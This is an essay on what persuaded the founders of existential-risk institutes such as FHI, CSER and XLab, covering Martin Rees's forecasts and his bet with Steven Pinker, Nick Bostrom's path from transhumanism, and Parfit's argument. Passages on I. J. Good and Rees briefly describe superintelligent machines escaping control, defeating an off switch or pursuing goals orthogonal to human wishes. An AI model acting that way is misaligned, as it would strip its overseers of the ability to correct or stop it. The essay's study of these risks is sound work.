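# What persuaded the physicists, astronomers and philosophers who founded existential-risk institutes

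## The institutes, their founders and the evidence about them

Existential-risk institutes are university centres and nonprofit organisations that study how humanity might die out, or lose its future for good, and what could prevent it. Five of the best known opened between 2005 and 2022: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the United States, and the Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) at the University of Chicago. Most of their founders came from physics, astronomy and philosophy, and several already had long careers in those fields. Martin Rees was Astronomer Royal, Huw Price had written on the philosophy of time, and Daniel Holz worked on black holes and gravitational waves. Stephen Hawking sat on CSER's advisory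 panel and spoke about the dangers in public, but he founded none of the five.

*A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) traces many of the institutes to the view that humanity needs powerful new technologies to reach a better future, and will only get there if it learns to develop them safely. Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI, spent part of the 1990s in an online community of transhumanists, people who want to radically improve human biology and lifespan.

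### Terms, and two older arguments

An existential risk is a threat that could end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, gave the journalist Richard Sergay much the same definition and two examples: an asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs, which might kill everyone, and a nuclear war, which might leave survivors on a planet so damaged that they could hardly rebuild civilisation. A global catastrophic risk is a threat of very large worldwide harm, whether or not humanity would recover. A war that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild within a century or two would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

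Founders do not always separate global catastrophes from existential ones. In Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026), Rees said his worst nightmare was an engineered pandemic or a breakdown of the world's electricity and internet networks. A long blackout would certainly be a global catastrophe. Whether it would be existential depends on what the survivors could rebuild, but Rees can worry about it without answering that question. So a founder of an existential-risk centre need not believe that extinction is likely, or even that it is the main thing to fear.

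Physicists assessed an existential risk long before anyone founded an institute to study such risks. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb might heat the air until its nitrogen nuclei began to fuse, and that the burning might then spread through the whole atmosphere. In 1946 Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the case against this in a classified Los Alamos report, LA-602, which Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in detail in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Burning can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air radiates it away, so the three men compared the two rates across a range of temperatures. Where the physics was uncertain, they chose the more dangerous assumption. Losses always exceeded gains, though the ratio between them, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at temperatures that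 only far larger bombs could produce. They ended by asking for further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experiment behind it. Beard and Bronson write that scientists quickly dismissed the worry. Wiescher and Langanke write that it lasted through the whole weapons-testing programme, and their account has more detail to support it. They describe how Oak Ridge National Laboratory acquired an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the missing reaction rates, which proved lower than LA-602 had assumed. LA-602 was written a year after the first bomb test, so it cannot show exactly what reasoning reassured people in July 1945.

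Nobody has an energy budget for the danger from highly intelligent machines, which later took up much of the institutes' attention. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes at Bletchley Park with Alan Turing, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that a machine able to outdo any human at every intellectual task could also design a better machine, which could design a better one again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine, he argued, would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers call a machine that far exceeds human ability in almost every field a superintelligence. Whether an explosion happens depends largely on whether the gains keep up. If each machine is 10 per cent abler than the one before,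 ability compounds without limit. If the first gain is 10 per cent and each later one is half its predecessor, ability levels off about 21 per cent above the starting point. Good's argument alone does not show which would happen. The University of Cambridge repeated the argument when it announced CSER in 2012, but wrongly said the paper had appeared in *New Scientist* rather than the annual *Advances in Computers*.

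### The five institutes

| Institute | Year | Founders and their disciplines | Early money | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, Oxford | 2005 | Nick Bostrom (philosophy, with physics and computational neuroscience) | James Martin, IT entrepreneur: enough for three years | Closed on 16 April 2024 |
| CSER, Cambridge | 2012 | Martin Rees (astrophysics), Huw Price (philosophy), Jaan Tallinn (software engineering) | Sponsors who covered a year of workshops, fundraising and outreach | Active, with a new director, S. M. Amadae |
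| FLI, United States | 2014 | Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre (physics), Jaan Tallinn (software engineering), Viktoriya Krakovna (statistics), Meia Chita-Tegmark (psychology) | Elon Musk: $10 million for AI safety research, January 2015 | Active; among XLab's funders |
| CFI, Cambridge | 2016 | Huw Price and Stephen Cave, its first academic and executive directors (both philosophy) | Leverhulme Trust: £10 million over ten years | Part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity; ten years from the launch fall in 2026 |
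| XLab, Chicago | 2022 | Daniel Holz (astrophysics and cosmology) | Open Philanthropy: $207,000 over 18 months | Active: undergraduate teaching and a summer fellowship |

AI safety, the purpose of Musk's gift, is research on making AI systems do what people intend and not cause serious harm.

The years in the table are less exact than they look. CSER's founders first went public in June 2012 as the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk, in a statement reprinted in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012). The University of Cambridge's announcement, *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* (2012), followed on 25 November and described only a proposal for a centre. The following year, FHI staff who were helping to raise money acknowledged in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study* that the founders had announced CSER before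 they had premises or long-term funding. An application to the European Research Council ranked highly but failed in the final round, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER funding update*. The first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, so for about three years CSER consisted mostly of its three well-known founders and a plan. The 2012 date is therefore more useful for dating the founders' opinions than the start of research, since all three must have made up their minds by June of that year.

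Later accounts can date the institutes' founding loosely. *Physics Today* puts Holz's founding of XLab "a few years" after CSER's, but the records suggest a gap of ten years. The earliest grant on record is Open Philanthropy's $207,000 for a student fellowship under the lab's first name, the Chicago School of Existential Risk. Open Philanthropy dates its earlier support for the lab to June 2022, and the summer programme began that year. The Future of Life Institute's *The University of Chicago* (2023) records a further $380,000 in July 2023, so one of the older institutes was by then funding the newest.

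The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) is the only one of the five known to have closed. In its closing statement, it blamed "administrative headwinds" within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. CSER, by contrast, has expanded into teaching. Its first master's class, of about 30 students from 14 countries, was due to graduate in July 2026, and the centre plans to admit doctoral students in 2027.

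### What "persuaded" can mean

When people say that an argument persuaded a scientist about existential risk, they may mean any of four things. The scientist may have come to believe that a risk is real, come to see it as urgent rather than a matter for later centuries, decided to act on it, or chosen to work on AI rather than pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. Deciding to act is a separate step, because plenty of people think a danger is both real and urgent but do nothing about it.

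Good's argument, if it succeeds, shows that an intelligence explosion is possible, but it gives no strong reason to expect one soon and no reason to start an institute in Cambridge. Founding an institute usually also takes a partner, a donor or a job that leaves time for it, and a founder can find one of these years after changing his mind about the danger.

At FHI, the steps came years apart. Bostrom published a paper on existential risks in 2002, so he thought them real by then. He acted in 2005, when Martin's money made it possible. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement in its first few years. AI became a major research subject only after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and found that the chapter on AI was growing too large. The institute held its first conference explicitly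 about AI in January 2011 and hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

Sandberg says that AI was already among the risks that most concerned FHI's members in the early years, before it became a core part of their research. He also says that money was short and that staff sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. His account therefore does not quite support the conclusion that Bostrom chose AI over other dangers around 2010. An institute's research topics are weak evidence of what its founder feared most, at least while someone else was choosing which projects to fund.

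Rees took the first three steps but, on the evidence so far, not the last. In 2003, nine years before he co-founded CSER, he put the chance that present civilisation would survive the century at no better than fifty-fifty. That is a much weaker claim than giving the same odds for the survival of the species. His work focused mostly on biotechnology, as Price remarked in *My Route to Existential Risk* soon after the launch, and an engineered pandemic still topped his list of risks in 2026.

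A founder also doesn't have to think disaster probable before acting. In their June 2012 statement, Rees, Price and Tallinn conceded that the seriousness of the risks "is difficult to assess", and gave that as a reason for concern in itself, considering how much is at stake. This is an argument about expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by its size. If everything could be lost, even a small or unknown chance matters. But such reasoning seems to justify worry about any disaster, however far-fetched, if the stakes are large enough. Bostrom's short 2009 paper *Pascal's Mugging* illustrates this difficulty with an unarmed mugger who talks a philosopher out of his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. The usual reply is that biotechnology and AI are not far-fetched, because people are visibly building them. But that reply brings back the question of whether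 the danger is real, which the appeal to stakes had seemed to avoid.

### What kinds of evidence there are

The best evidence of what a founder believed at a given time is something he said at that time, such as the June 2012 statement. Nobody could have adjusted it afterwards to fit how CSER or AI turned out, and the beliefs in it must have formed by then. But people write launch statements to win over donors and colleagues, so they include the arguments they expect others to accept, which may not be the ones that persuaded the writers.

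The founder's later recollection is often the only evidence of private influences such as a conversation, a book or a bad night's sleep. Price's essay is a fairly good example because he published it in the *New York Times* in January 2013, only about a year and a half after the taxi ride with Tallinn that it describes. Sandberg wrote his history of FHI in 2024, nineteen years after the founding, and he calls it an oral history that will be neither unbiased nor complete. Such recollections deserve real weight as evidence of which argument or person mattered. They deserve more if they are early, and still more if a date or document supports them. A dated document should outweigh any memory of when something happened.

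Reports by other people rank last as evidence, unless the reporter was in the room or quotes someone who was. For example, Ough repeats a story that Bostrom got his funding for FHI because he sat beside Martin at an Oxford donors' dinner, but he labels it "FHI lore" and adds that the details are hazy after twenty years. Martin's 2005 gift to Oxford of more than £70 million is documented, as is the small share of it that paid for FHI. The dinner may have happened too, but the story is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion.

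Institutes' own histories belong in this last group, even when a founder probably approved the wording. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *About us* page begins the centre's history with Rees's warning at the start of the century, then goes straight to the three founders setting out together in 2012. The warning may have led to the centre, as a reader would naturally suppose, but the page skips the nine years in between, when Price and Tallinn became involved.

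## Martin Rees: from nuclear weapons and biotechnology to a Cambridge centre

CSER begins its own history with the warning in Martin Rees's book *Our Final Century*, published in May 2003 and titled *Our Final Hour* in the United States. In a lecture that the *New Statesman* ran as *Martin Rees* (2014), Rees recalled that he had put a question mark after the British title, but his publisher deleted it.

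The case Rees made in *Our final hour* (2003) had little to do with AI. Its chapters cover nuclear weapons, terrorism, asteroids, environmental damage and risky experiments, and none has a title about computers. The philosopher A. C. Grayling described the threats as nuclear, biological and environmental in *Apocalypse Now*, his review for the *Literary Review*. The physicist Robert Park did list superintelligent computers among the book's hazards, along with engineered pathogens and runaway nanomachines, in *End of the world?*, his review for *Issues in Science and Technology*.

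### The argument of the book

Rees starts by noting that asteroids, earthquakes and volcanoes pose no more risk each year than they did to the Neanderthals. People have survived these dangers for thousands of centuries, which is some evidence that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is low.

In *Existential Risks*, a paper for a Vatican conference in May 2014, Rees pointed out that people have lived with man-made threats too briefly to be confident of surviving them for long. Nuclear weapons came first, but he expected biology and computing to be harder to control. Building a hydrogen bomb takes large, specialised plants that other countries can look for, whereas modifying a virus takes only small equipment that many universities and companies own for ordinary reasons.

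The power to do mass harm would therefore spread to small groups and even to individuals. In an article for *Times Higher Education* shortly before the book came out, Rees imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine", where one irrational act or one mistake could kill everybody. He doubted that things would get that far, because such a world might collapse first. But he thought that long before then, millions of people would be able to cause as much harm as the worst terrorist attacks of the time. He used the phrase "error or terror" to cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

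Rees's worry depends on how many people have the means to start an epidemic and how likely each is to use them, and he had no measurement of either. If a million people had the means, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using them in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 63 per cent. If each person's chance were one in a hundred million, the total would fall to 1 per cent.

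Rees did not expect regulation to solve the problem. In 1975 leading molecular biologists at Asilomar in California agreed to refrain from certain gene-splicing experiments, and he often cites this as an encouraging precedent. But the field is now much larger, more international and more commercial. He thinks worldwide rules on biotechnology would be about as hard to enforce as drug laws.

In later talks he added that modern societies are fragile. He said in 2014 that English villages kept functioning after the Black Death killed half their people, whereas a modern society might break down once hospitals overflowed, while the death rate was still a fraction of 1 per cent. Covid-19 has since weakened this part of his argument, because it overwhelmed hospitals in several countries in 2020 and 2021 and social order mostly survived.

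### What the fifty-fifty estimate means

In the book Rees gave odds of "no better than fifty-fifty" that present civilisation would survive the century. He explained in an interview for Vision's *Our Fragile Future* that he meant a 50 per cent chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. He thought it unlikely that "everyone is going to be wiped out". In *Dark Material* (2006), a lecture in memory of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, he said that a war between the superpowers could have killed a billion people.

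Journalists have often reported it as the odds of human survival. The website io9 did so in 2012, in an article based on an interview with Rees, and Yetman (2026) did so again in November 2026, in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving*. The publishers are partly to blame, since one British edition had the subtitle *The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*.

A 50 per cent chance of disaster, spread evenly over the century, comes to about 0.7 per cent a year. When io9 asked Rees in 2012 whether his odds had changed, he said they were "about the same". His answer was reasonable enough, because at that rate nine years without a disaster raise the chance of getting to 2100 safely only from 50 to about 53 per cent.

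Rees did not calculate the figure. He told Vision that he had given talks for many years on arms control, the environment and the responsibilities of scientists, and that he built the book from his notes, quoting specialists on subjects outside his expertise. The journalist Sean Illing wrote in *Vox interviews Martin Rees* (2018) that Rees reached the estimate after surveying the ways humanity could destroy itself. The risk of nuclear war may account for much of the estimate. In his 2006 lecture, Rees said one would have to be optimistic to put the probability much below 50 per cent. He apparently meant the probability of a new nuclear stand-off between superpowers within a hundred years, which would not necessarily lead to war.

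His other numbers are just as rough. In November 2014 he said that the yearly risk of nuclear destruction during the Cold War was about 10,000 times the risk from asteroids, and that an asteroid big enough to cause a global catastrophe arrives roughly every ten million years. That makes the nuclear risk 0.1 per cent a year, or about 4 per cent over forty years. But in May of that year he had said that a natural disaster as bad as nuclear war happens about once in a million years. With that interval, the same multiplier gives 1 per cent a year, or about a third over forty years. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis alone at between one in three and evens. Rees was giving orders of magnitude, and it makes sense to read his fifty-fifty estimate the same way.

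### The charge of guesswork

The Independent's reviewer called Rees's estimate "pretty much guesswork" in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, though he blamed the nature of the dangers more than the author. In *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, the former diplomat Crispin Tickell doubted the figure because he had more faith in human ingenuity and good sense. Like Rees's estimate, Tickell's view was a judgement that did not rest on a model.

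Park made a more specific criticism. He put the chance of "grey goo", in which self-copying nanomachines turn the world into more of themselves, at zero. He argued that bacteria already copy themselves using whatever they can feed on, and stop when the local food runs out. Rees also thought the scenario very unlikely and discussed it as an example of a tiny risk with enormous stakes, so dropping it would hardly change his estimate. But critics can test parts of the argument, as Park did, even if nobody can calculate the overall probability.

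Rees has answered the charge of guesswork in several ways. He told Vision that people who found him too pessimistic were "in denial" about what technology would let individuals do, but this gives no reason to believe the number. Years later, on a podcast with the physicist Sean Carroll, he conceded that nobody can quantify the probability of an event that has never happened, and said this is why people tend to underestimate such events. People may well ignore what they cannot measure, but without evidence an estimate could just as easily be too high.

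He also doubts that a model would remove the need for judgement. His favourite example is the fear that a particle accelerator might create strangelets, hypothetical particles that could convert the whole Earth into matter like themselves. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been colliding at higher energies throughout the galaxy without causing such a conversion. This reassures Rees, who told Carroll that he does not worry about the accelerators at all. Yet he would feel uncomfortable telling a congressional committee that there was less than one chance in a billion that he was wrong, because the whole theory might be mistaken. If a theory has even one chance in a thousand of being wrong, a probability of one in a billion calculated from it deserves little trust. Engineered viruses are harder to assess because there is no comparable natural evidence to check against.

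His best reply is that the case for research does not depend on the exact probability of disaster. In Scientific American's *Meet the Co-Founder of an Apocalypse Think Tank*, he said that CSER would have justified its cost if it cut the probability of catastrophe by one part in a million. He told Carroll one part in a thousand. Either way, a 5 per cent chance of disaster this century would justify a small research centre about as well as a 50 per cent chance.

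### The bet with Steven Pinker

Rees gave one of his forecasts a deadline. On Long Bets, a website for public wagers, he predicted that a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties. They all had to fall within six months, and those six months had to begin by the end of 2020. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017, with $400 at stake for charity. Both set out their arguments in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021).

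Pinker argued that people treat pessimists as serious and optimists as naive, which distorts their sense of the odds, and that past predictions of doom had all proved false. He thought that if a very specific kind of disaster has never happened, the odds are against it. He also disputed the argument about empowered individuals, saying that few people want senseless destruction and only a fraction of them have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. Rees answered that many years of gradual progress can lull people into overconfidence, because one rare, extreme event can wipe out the gains. Pinker agreed that pandemics and wars have thick-tailed distributions, meaning that the very worst cases are unlikely but not astronomically so, but he and Rees disagreed about how thick the tail was.

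Covid-19 then killed far more than a million people, but Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics. The result therefore depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory. In January 2021 most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but both men thought the evidence was too weak and postponed settling the bet.

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a rule for settling their bet, as the science writer Matt Ridley reported in December 2024. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 named public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Ridley, who believes the virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan, went through the list and found that none had. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) already wrote of "my winning the bet", but he agreed with Ridley that this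 did not resolve the scientific question. By then Rees thought the odds had tilted towards a leak, and even Pinker put the probability at 0.6.

By contrast, a group of scientists that advised the World Health Organization concluded in June 2025 that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. Twenty-three of its members report this conclusion in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*.

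Pinker's win is fairly weak evidence that he had the better judgement. Suppose Rees put the chance of such an event by the deadline at 50 per cent and Pinker put it at 5 per cent. If no such event happened, the evidence favours Pinker's view by 95 to 50, or nearly two to one. If Covid came from a laboratory, the evidence favours Rees's view by ten to one. A million casualties is also far below the setback to civilisation that Rees had in mind in 2003, so the bet has little bearing on his fifty-fifty estimate.

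### The Cold War and the arms-control scientists

Rees usually traces his concern to the Cold War. He was a student during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and took part "anxiously" in vigils and demonstrations. He says he would have been more frightened if he had known how close the danger was. Robert McNamara, then the US defence secretary, admitted only in retirement that the world had come within a hairbreadth of nuclear war.

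Rees holds up the Polish physicist Rotblat as an example. Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Hitler might get the bomb first. He left once that was no longer a credible danger, and Rees says he was the only scientist who did. In 1955 he encouraged Bertrand Russell to write a manifesto on the dangers of nuclear weapons and got Einstein to sign it. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, where American and Soviet scientists could talk when their governments had few formal channels. Rees credits these contacts with easing the way to the partial test ban treaty of 1963.

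In the same lecture Rees cited Hans Bethe, the chief theorist at Los Alamos, who by 1995 was urging scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. He also quoted Solly Zuckerman, longtime chief scientific adviser to the British government, who came to think that scientists in weapons laboratories drove the arms race more than the generals did. Rees concluded that scientists should care how their discoveries are used, as parents care about their grown-up children, even though they cannot control those uses. He ended by calling for people like Rotblat among biologists, computer experts and environmentalists.

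Rees gave this lecture three years after the book, at an event to honour Rotblat. In it he describes what these men did but doesn't say that any of them changed his mind. His remark to Vision about years of talks on arms control is better evidence that the subject led him to write the book. In 2014 he also recalled with admiration how the Pontifical Academy of Sciences had pressed heads of state in the 1980s to reduce their nuclear arsenals. The arms-control scientists probably influenced him most by showing what a worried scientist could do.

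Rees's history is not always exact. In the Vatican paper he wrote that Bethe and two colleagues had checked, before the first bomb test, whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. But LA-602, the report on that question, came after the test, and Bethe did not co-write it, so Rees may have conflated two episodes.

### Wells, the cosmos and the philosophers

Rees opened both of his 2014 talks by quoting a lecture H. G. Wells gave at the Royal Institution in 1902. Wells said that everything humanity had achieved was only "the dream before the awakening", but also that nobody could show why a comet, a plague or some madness should not end the human story. Rees says he quotes Wells because of this mixture of hope and anxiety, but he never says that the lecture persuaded him of anything.

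Astronomy matters more to his case. The Sun has about six billion years left, longer than it took humans to evolve from the first life, so Rees sees no reason to think that humans are the end of evolution. If intelligence is rare, he told Carroll, then what happens to humanity matters to the whole galaxy. In 2003 he wrote that a cosmic perspective "sharpens" his concern about the present century.

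He connects this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's question of how much worse it would be for a disaster to kill everyone than to kill 90 per cent of humanity. Rees thinks it would be much worse, even though the death toll would be only slightly higher, because it would also prevent all future generations and whatever might have evolved from them.

This reasoning applies only weakly to the disaster in the fifty-fifty estimate. Losing six billion years of future makes extinction terrible, but Rees thinks extinction unlikely. He gives even odds to a disaster that people would survive, and if they recovered within a few centuries, they would lose very little of that future. He accepted the distinction in the Vatican paper, calling the bioterror and network failures he had been describing "strictly speaking not 'existential'". He then argued that truly existential disasters deserve more attention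 even at odds of a billion to one against.

"The Doomsday Philosophers", a short chapter in the 2003 book, covers the doomsday argument, which gives a very different reason to expect humanity to end early. According to *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*, the astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie took it up. Suppose 100 billion people have been born so far. The chance of being among those first 100 billion is one in two if 200 billion people will ever live, but one in 2,000 if 200 trillion will. On this reasoning, someone who began by thinking the two totals equally likely should then favour the smaller one by a thousand to one.

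A blogger who otherwise admired the book complained in *If We're Doomed, it's not from First Principles* (2004) that this argument was much less plausible than the rest. Rees seems not to have relied on it. The chapter is about six pages long, and when he defended his estimate to Vision he talked about technology and nuclear war.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had warned in *Wired* in 2000 that new technologies would give individuals the power of mass destruction. His warning is very close to Rees's main point, but Rees does not mention Joy, Leslie or Bostrom in his 2006 lecture or his May 2014 paper. In 2006 he referred to "what some people call 'existential risks'", the term Bostrom had used in his 2002 paper.

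### AI, from 2003 to 2026

Rees said little about machines in the 2006 lecture. He mentioned robotics in passing and said that the work of the futurist Ray Kurzweil was a reason to keep minds open, "or at least ajar". He said much more about AI after CSER's launch. In May 2014 he repeated I. J. Good's argument about an intelligence explosion and said that people might have to confront the science-fiction scenario of a network that develops a mind of its own.

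By November 2014 he had added that such a machine might have goals "utterly orthogonal to human wishes". Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out in July, and one of its main claims is that intelligence and goals are "orthogonal", so a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. Bostrom was also on CSER's first list of advisers. Rees does not say where he got the word, but his new colleagues and their reading probably had some effect on how he talked about AI.

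In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), Rees wrote that experts on AI disagree about "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel". He accepted, in other words, that machines would go on overtaking people. But his order of priorities stayed the same, and that year he told *Scientific American* that bioerror and bioterror topped his personal list for the next 10 to 20 years.

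Rees was most explicit in his interview with Sergay, recorded around 2017. He said nobody could call a machine takeover impossible, but he thought it "rather remote". He mentioned other people's view that "real stupidity" would be a bigger threat than artificial intelligence for the next decade or two. His own worries included ordinary uses of AI, such as an algorithm that helps send someone to prison when neither the machine nor its owner can explain the decision. He thought an off switch might not be enough against a more powerful system, because people might not know what was happening until it was too late.

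Rees said this years before the AI systems of the mid-2020s, and he was judging the technology of that time when he used the word "remote". His published fears have hardly changed since. Two chapters of the CSER collection *The Era of Global Risk* are about AI, but Rees opens his preface with his long-standing point that this is the first century in which one species can determine the future of the biosphere. In 2026 his worst nightmare was still a pandemic or a blackout rather than a machine takeover.

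### Why a centre

When io9 asked him in 2012 which technology worried him most, Rees said it was too early to rank them. He complained that academics mostly ignored or dismissed these risks. He told Sergay that many people worried about plane crashes and carcinogens in food, but at most a few dozen were thinking about disasters that might happen only once. He wanted CSER to draw up a fuller register of extreme risks, separate the credible ones from science fiction, and work out how to make society more resilient to them.

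All this follows from views Rees published in 2003, so he did not need to change his mind about the danger to help found CSER. By 2012 he had gained two partners, Price and Tallinn, who wanted to start a centre and were more worried about AI than he was.

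## Nick Bostrom: the founding of FHI and the writing others read

Unlike Martin Rees, who came to the subject through the Cold War, Nick Bostrom started from the hope that technology would let people live much longer and think much better. He then began to ask what could go wrong on the way. He also gave the field its name.

### From Helsingborg to the Extropians

Bostrom grew up in Helsingborg, in southern Sweden. In 1989, as a teenager, he took an anthology of nineteenth-century German philosophy to a forest clearing. Khatchadourian's (2015) *New Yorker* profile, *The Doomsday Invention*, describes the euphoric insight he had there into how much a person could learn. It turned him into a fanatical student, but it had nothing to do with extinction. He finished school from home, took a first degree in philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI at Gothenburg, and went on to postgraduate degrees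 in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience.

In 1995 Bostrom wrote a poem in Swedish about a general who oversleeps and gallops after his departed troops. The general hears a jet overhead and realises that courage is no match for machines. Khatchadourian relied on Bostrom's own summary of the poem, but it suggests that Bostrom was already thinking about human obsolescence before he found the Extropians. He joined this transhumanist group's mailing list in 1996, as a graduate student in London. Its members hoped to end disease, ageing and death, and they wanted superintelligent machines to help. Within two years he had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. A friend from those years told Khatchadourian that Bostrom's interest in science grew out of a desire "to live forever, basically".

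Bostrom also saw the danger early, arguing in a 1990s paper that people would probably create superior artificial intellects even if nobody could guarantee they would be harmless. Another member of the list, the self-taught American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, began as an enthusiast for AI and later became terrified of it. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, reports that the two men often corresponded but does not show who influenced whom. Bostrom's acknowledgements in his 2002 paper on existential risks don't settle the question either. He thanks John Leslie and Bill Joy, who had both already published warnings, but not Yudkowsky.

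Bostrom wrote his doctoral thesis on the doomsday argument, but apparently the argument did not persuade him. In his 2002 paper he called it highly controversial and said that applying it to humanity's situation would be a mistake. He did keep an interest in observation selection effects, the biases that arise because only survivors are present to look at the record. Rees would soon take some comfort from the fact that people have survived natural disasters for thousands of centuries. Bostrom pointed out that even if disasters sterilised most Earth-like planets, any observers would still find themselves on one that had escaped. In 2005 he and the physicist Max Tegmark published a way of correcting for this bias.

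### James Martin's money

Bostrom arrived at Oxford in 2003 on a British Academy fellowship. He already knew of James Martin, who later paid for FHI, and Martin had produced a documentary in which he appeared. Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin planned to fund research on the future. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office.

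Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point in what followed. The well-known story of the donors' dinner is second-hand, because Bostrom can no longer remember which dinner happened when and Martin died in 2013. Ough warns readers about this in a footnote, but later in the same chapter he states as fact that the two men sat together. A dinner may have helped, but Bostrom also had a friend with inside knowledge, an official route to the donor and some prior acquaintance with him, any of which might have been enough.

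It isn't clear that Martin needed much persuading either. Sandberg recalls that Martin saw the twenty-first century as a "make or break century", a view that suited FHI well. Martin gave the institute £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than 2 per cent of the £70 million or more he gave Oxford. He was funding a whole school of research centres, and FHI's role was to look for long-term problems the others might miss.

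### The 2002 definition

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a worldwide recession is global and endurable. He also considered a Nazi-style empire that lasts for a decade endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from it. An existential risk is global and terminal. In his words, it would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

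In his definition, Bostrom wrote "Earth-originating intelligent life" where most people would have written "humanity", so the replacement of humans by worthy artificial descendants need not count as a disaster. But a world in which billions of people live comfortably and technology stops advancing for good would count, and he listed "technological arrest" among the possibilities. The second half of the definition therefore contains a judgement about what humanity ought to become. Someone who doesn't want people to become "posthuman" can fear extinction as much as Bostrom does and still reject that half.

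This makes his best-known estimate hard to compare with Rees's. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, though he called this a subjective opinion and gave no time limit. His estimate includes some futures in which nobody dies early. It leaves out any war or plague from which civilisation would recover, whereas Rees's fifty-fifty estimate was mostly about such setbacks.

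Bostrom ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by probability. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living, a badly programmed superintelligence, and an engineered pathogen. Perhaps the order should not carry too much weight, since he offered it as a basis for discussion and had presented an early version of the paper in April 2001 to the Foresight Institute, a group devoted to nanotechnology. But he also recommended getting superintelligence early because it could help with the other dangers, which suggests that he did not fear AI above everything else.

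### Parfit's comparison

Bostrom needed a reason to treat existential risks as a separate class, and Derek Parfit had supplied one in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit posed the original version of the question that Rees takes up, comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people would probably say that the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. They are right if they are counting deaths, because with eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill only 80 million more.

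Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because 80 million survivors could rebuild and the rest of human history would depend on them. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, based on an interview with a CSER philosopher, includes Nick Beckstead's rough calculation of how long that history might be. If humanity has a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years and, if it gets that far, a 1 per cent chance of lasting 100 trillion, its expected future is at least 10 billion years.

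Parfit's conclusion holds only if the survivors have a better than even chance of recovering. If the chance is even, the first war already destroys half of humanity's expected future and killing the survivors destroys the other half, so the first war is worse because it kills far more people. FHI's researchers saw that the line between catastrophe and extinction was blurred. When Khatchadourian sat in on one of their seminars in 2015, they were discussing whether a continent-wide famine could set off political events that ended in extinction, and whether such a famine therefore deserved as much attention as an existential risk.

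Bostrom published his own version of the argument in 2003, and Parfit was not among the five people he thanked for comments. Bostrom and Sandberg both lodged in Parfit's house in Oxford in FHI's early days, but Sandberg moved in in January 2006. The dates therefore offer little support for the idea that Parfit passed the argument on to them in conversation at home.

### The price of delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with an argument for settling space quickly. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10 trillion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If each person lived about a century, every second of delay in settling it would mean the loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives. If the inhabitants were digital minds running on computers powered by the stars,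 Bostrom put the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

He then argued that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices can bring progress forward by years or decades. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

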